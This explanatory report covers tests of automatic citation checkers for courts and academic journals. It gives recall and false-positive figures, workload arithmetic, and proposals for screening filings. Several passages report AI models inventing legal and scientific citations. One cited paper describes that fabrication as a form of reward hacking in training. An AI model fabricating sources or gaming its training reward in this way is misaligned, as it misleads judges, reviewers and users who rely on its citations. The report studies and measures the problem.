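On 5 November the project received a single email claiming 45 vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanning service, which the project had asked to join. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five of the vulnerabilities. Another 36 findings were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 findings were real problems, a far higher share than in the 2025 reports. The maintainers still spent days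 assessing them, and eleven of the bugs remained unfixed nearly two weeks later. Stenberg wrote that the project might leave the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

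## Tests of automatic citation checking

Automatic citation checkers are meant to give courts and journals a quick way to test whether sources are real and support the claims they are cited for, much as a curl maintainer can often confirm a reported bug by running a small program that triggers it. In published tests, the best checkers found most of the errors, but many also flagged large numbers of sound citations, and a person has to look at every flag.

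### How a checker works

A basic checker extracts each citation from a document and looks it up in a database. It flags a citation if the database has no match or lists a different work under the same number. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes such a service from Free Law Project, a US nonprofit. The service compares citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener, the nonprofit's free database of court opinions. A fuller checker also retrieves the source, searches it for the quoted words and uses an AI model to judge whether it supports the claim.

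Liu and colleagues built a checker that does all of this. Its AI model takes one action at a time, such as a database lookup, a web search or a search within an opinion. After each action, it updates a list of the citations, quotations and legal claims in the text, marking each as correct, false or undecided.

One brief cited page 608 of a law report for two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. The first lookup failed, apparently because the database lists cases by their opening page. The model then tried page 599, where *Mohawk* begins, and found both phrases. CourtListener's copy had no page numbers, so the model did not judge whether page 608 was correct. A checker that stopped after the failed lookup would have flagged a sound citation.

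### The Princeton test

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a test set of 1,300 short texts, to measure how well such checkers work. They took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs filed before chatbots existed and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are AI-written summaries of real rulings, and 258 of these summaries were wrong.

The researchers ran five models on 390 of these texts, with and without search tools. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Opus 4.8 model. OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 58.2% of the errors without search tools and 84.4% with them. The other four models caught between 41% and 67% with search tools.

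| | GPT-5 with search tools | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases caught | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name mismatches caught | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pages caught | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotations caught | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content caught | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors caught | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Share of flags that were real errors | 40.8% | 76.1% |

In an earlier blog post, Liu and colleagues reported a similar overall recall for GPT-5, 82.8%, but only 18.2% for wrong-page errors. Even the newer wrong-page figure has a margin of error of 16 percentage points either way.

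GPT-5's perfect score on non-existent cases may overstate its ability to detect them. The researchers cited these cases to law reports that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. A chatbot is more likely to imitate a real series or database number, as ChatGPT did with *Hockett* in the Kansas brief. A checker then has to distinguish an invented case from a real one that its database lacks, which is much harder. The planted misquotations, on the other hand, were unusually subtle. They differed from the original by only a word or two, whereas many of the quotations in *Noland* appeared nowhere in the cited opinions.

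Real briefs are also much longer than these excerpts, half of which had no more than two citations. GPT-5 could take up to 30 actions per excerpt, and it reached that limit in 29.5% of them. It averaged more than four actions per citation, so a brief with 30 citations would take over 130 actions. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations, and they expect checkers to become less reliable on such long documents.

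Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a newer, free checker that its developers tested on 26 complete court filings containing false citations. The checker takes about eight minutes per document, but the announcement does not give its recall or false positive rate.

### False alarms and missing law reports

Liu and colleagues measured false positives on 132 real citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. The weaker models tended to treat a missing record as proof that the case was fake.

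The other results allow a rough estimate of the rate for all sound citations. The full set contains about 306 sound citations for every 100 bad ones. GPT-5 would catch 84 of those 100, and since only 40.8% of its flags were real errors, it would also raise about 122 false ones:

*122 ÷ 306 ≈ 40%*

The same calculation gives about 6% for Claude Code. Both estimates are approximate because one citation can produce several flags. GPT-5's overall rate is higher than its rate on the missing cases, so many of its false alarms probably concern quotations or content rather than whether the case exists.

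Paywalls make false alarms more likely. About a tenth of the citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener, mostly because they used numbers assigned by the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis. GPT-5 confirmed one of these, the real 2006 ruling *Walters v. Benedict College*, by finding another court document that cited it. That method could also approve a fabricated case, because some judges' orders have cited fabricated cases. Claude Code searched for the text of opinions cited by Westlaw or Lexis number, which can confirm that a case exists but not that its number is right.

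About a fifth of the copies of opinions that the checkers found had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain the poor scores on wrong pages. A court could avoid much of the problem by connecting a checker to a commercial database, but a self-represented litigant usually could not. Canada's free national database was open to people but did not allow AI agents to search it when the Princeton researchers wrote their blog post.

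### How many flags are real

False positives matter so much because most citations are sound. In an invented example, a court receives 1,000 briefs with 30 citations each, and 1% of the citations are fabricated. A checker catches all 300 fabrications but also wrongly flags 2% of the 29,700 sound citations, or 594. Court staff need 149 hours to examine the 894 flags at ten minutes each, compared with 1,500 hours to check all 30,000 citations at three minutes each.

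Only about a third of the flags are real errors. The general formula is

*share of flags that are real = r × e ÷ (r × e + f × (1 − e))*

where *r* is the checker's recall, *e* is the share of citations that are false and *f* is the false positive rate. The table keeps full recall and a 2% false positive rate but changes the share of false citations.

| Citations that are false | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Total hours | Time per error found |
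|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,500 | 570 | 72% | 345 | 14 minutes |
| 1% | 300 | 594 | 34% | 149 | 30 minutes |
| 0.2% | 60 | 599 | 9% | 110 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 0.02% | 6 | 600 | 1% | 101 | Nearly 17 hours |

As submitters make fewer errors, the court's work falls much more slowly than the number of errors it finds, because staff must still check the false alarms. When 1% or fewer of the citations are false, the checker still saves over 90% of the time needed to check every citation. But staff may stop examining flags carefully if only one in every hundred is a real error.

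In the 1% example, a checker with a false positive rate above about 29% would take more time than it saved. At its estimated rate of 40% in the Princeton test, GPT-5 would raise about 12,000 flags, which would take 2,000 hours to examine. Claude Code's flags would take about 330 hours, but it would miss 112 of the 300 false citations. The comparison is a little unfair to both tools because they also look for misquotations and misrepresented content, which a three-minute lookup would usually miss.

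### Checkers for research papers

Academic references are easier to look up than legal citations because several large databases are free. Even so, Badalova and Mayr found high false positive rates in July 2026 when they ran five free tools on three documents. They had checked all 104 references by hand and found problems with 33.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
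|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools often misread references in PDFs or searched databases that did not include the cited work. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, and their rates might be quite different on other documents. Hallucinator wrongly flagged 39% of the sound references in this test. When Stringhini and Blackburn ran it on 50 NeurIPS papers, it wrongly flagged 65 sound references, or about 2.6%. AI conference papers share a standard layout and mostly cite well-indexed work, so the tool probably had an easier task there.

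*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a larger test, with 2,526 real and altered references. Most of the real ones came from AI conference papers. The 13 tools tested wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of the real references. The tool with the lowest rate only checked whether a reference's permanent identifier worked, and it caught 21.8% of the false references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% but wrongly flagged 16.1% of the real ones. If 2% of references were false, about one in every six to ten references flagged by the best tools would be false, compared with fewer than one in 35 for the worst.

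When GPT-5.1 could make up to five database lookups per reference, it caught 96.7% of false references, up from 83.7% without lookups, but its false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though each database lacks some real papers.

Combining a conventional program with an AI model worked much better. The program handled the clear cases first, and the model examined only the rest. The best version caught 99% of false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of sound ones. If 2% of references were false, about one in three flagged references would be false. The researchers developed the conventional program alongside the test, so they treat the measured performance as an upper bound.

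A journal cannot assume that a tool will keep performing as it did in a test. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose to 75.9% on papers published after its training data ended, and journals mostly receive papers that cite recent work. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September, when the researchers repeated the test through an outside service. They also found that the ranking of tools depends on what counts as a hallucination. Conferences disagree, for example, on whether to count a real paper cited with the wrong venue.

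### How often newer models invent citations

The share of flags that are correct also depends on which models people use to write. Liu and colleagues studied this for free versions of ChatGPT. They took court filings that contained AI fabrications and reconstructed 92 prompts the writers might have used. They gave these prompts to eight default models released between late 2023 and late 2025, then checked more than 8,000 case citations against CourtListener and Westlaw.

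The share of false citations rose from 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024 to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, an increase too large to be chance. The study did not count misquotations or misrepresented cases, so the full error rates were probably higher. But GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and these figures do not show how often current models produce false citations.

In later tests, models differed widely in how often they invented citations. *NitiBench+*, the November 2026 test on Thai law, found that Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited from memory, while some small or open models invented 11% to 24% of theirs. With a search tool, the leading commercial models invented almost none. Statute sections may be easier for models to recall than court cases, since there are fewer of them and people cite them more often.

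Models were much less reliable on medical papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026) tested models without web search and found that their fabrication rates varied roughly tenfold. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half of the requests. Declining is the right response when a model does not know a reference, but it makes the fabrication rate look lower. If a model declines 50 of 100 requests and fabricates a reference in 10, a fifth of the references it gives are false.

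*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) suggests that fabrication has also persisted because most developers find it too expensive to check citations during training, so an invented citation earns the same reward as a real one. If so, cheaper and more accurate checkers could reduce fabrication during training as well as catch fake citations later.

If Fable 5.2's rate on Thai statutes applied to all the briefs in the example above, about six of the 30,000 citations would be invented (the table's last row), and finding them would take 101 hours. A court might reasonably decide to check only some of these briefs, but it cannot tell which ones came from a model that invents a fifth of its citations.

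### Errors that no lookup can find

A citation that passes every lookup can still mislead a judge. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Commercial databases can identify many overturned decisions, and Free Law Project is building a free tool to do this, but only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice a harmful concession.

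Changes in the law create a similar problem, because a model can cite the correct section of a statute but read the wrong version of it. *NitiBench+* examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half cited law that had since been amended or repealed.

In a 2014 case, a woman claimed the old-age payment of her sister, who had died without closer relatives. The court refused because the law at the time did not count siblings as heirs. A model using today's text, which does count them, concluded that she should receive the money. The section number would have passed a lookup under either version of the law.

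Invented sections of law had almost disappeared in *NitiBench+*, but legal reasoning still had clear room for improvement. The best model scored 7.78 out of 10 on a scale based on the Thai bar examination.

Checkers also examine only what a document cites, so finding an important precedent that the writer left out requires a separate search. They also cannot tell whether a scientist ran the experiment that a paper describes.

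### Who should run the checker

Submitters can usually deal with a flag faster than recipients can, because they should know where they found each source and may still have it open. If they needed three minutes per flag instead of ten, the 894 flags in the first example would take 45 hours instead of 149. They could also correct an error before anyone relied on it. But people who do not check their citations may not run a checker either, so recipients need a way to make them run one.

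National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* proposes that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite. The court's electronic filing system would reject any document that lacked one of these copies. Another National Law Review article instead proposes requiring a link from each citation to an authoritative source.

Copies would also help with the paywall problem, because a checker could compare quotations and page numbers with the opinions supplied. Copies alone would not prove that a case is real, since the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* responded to a demand for copies by filing opinions that ChatGPT had invented. People without a commercial subscription might be unable to supply copies of real cases, so courts would have to give them access or exempt them.

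If the court ran the checker, it could charge for the work. At $50 an hour for staff time, examining the 894 flags would cost $7,450, or $7.45 per brief. Charging every filer would make careful filers pay for others' mistakes. If the court charged only for confirmed fabrications, it would need about $25 for each to cover the staff time, far less than the fines courts now impose. But at an error rate of 0.02%, it would need about $840 for each.

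Liu and colleagues want courts to try automatic screening at or before filing, so that clerks could spend more time helping self-represented litigants. They point to Los Angeles County, which worked with Stanford to introduce AI tools that check for defects in default judgments (rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit). No court seems to have published results from screening all its filings for false citations.

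AI conferences have more experience with automatic checking. ACL ran its software only on the final versions of accepted papers, but ICLR (2026) screened submissions and described how it handled the flags. Its system searched bibliographic databases and the web, and had a "significant false positive rate". It flagged one real paper, for example, because the authors had translated its title into English. Area chairs examined the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked every one themselves. At least three people reviewed each affected paper. ICLR rejected the papers with confirmed fabrications and let authors appeal. It says the screening partly explains its relatively high desk rejection rate that year.

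A court would have even more reason to keep people involved, because a litigant whose filing bounces could miss a deadline. With a 2% false positive rate, the chance that a brief with 30 sound citations gets at least one false flag is

*1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%*

if the false flags are independent of one another. A system that automatically rejected every flagged brief would therefore turn away nearly half of the briefs with no errors at all. It could instead show the flags to the filer, accept the brief on time and allow a few days to correct each citation or supply a copy of the source. Court staff would then need to examine only the flags that the filer had disputed or ignored.
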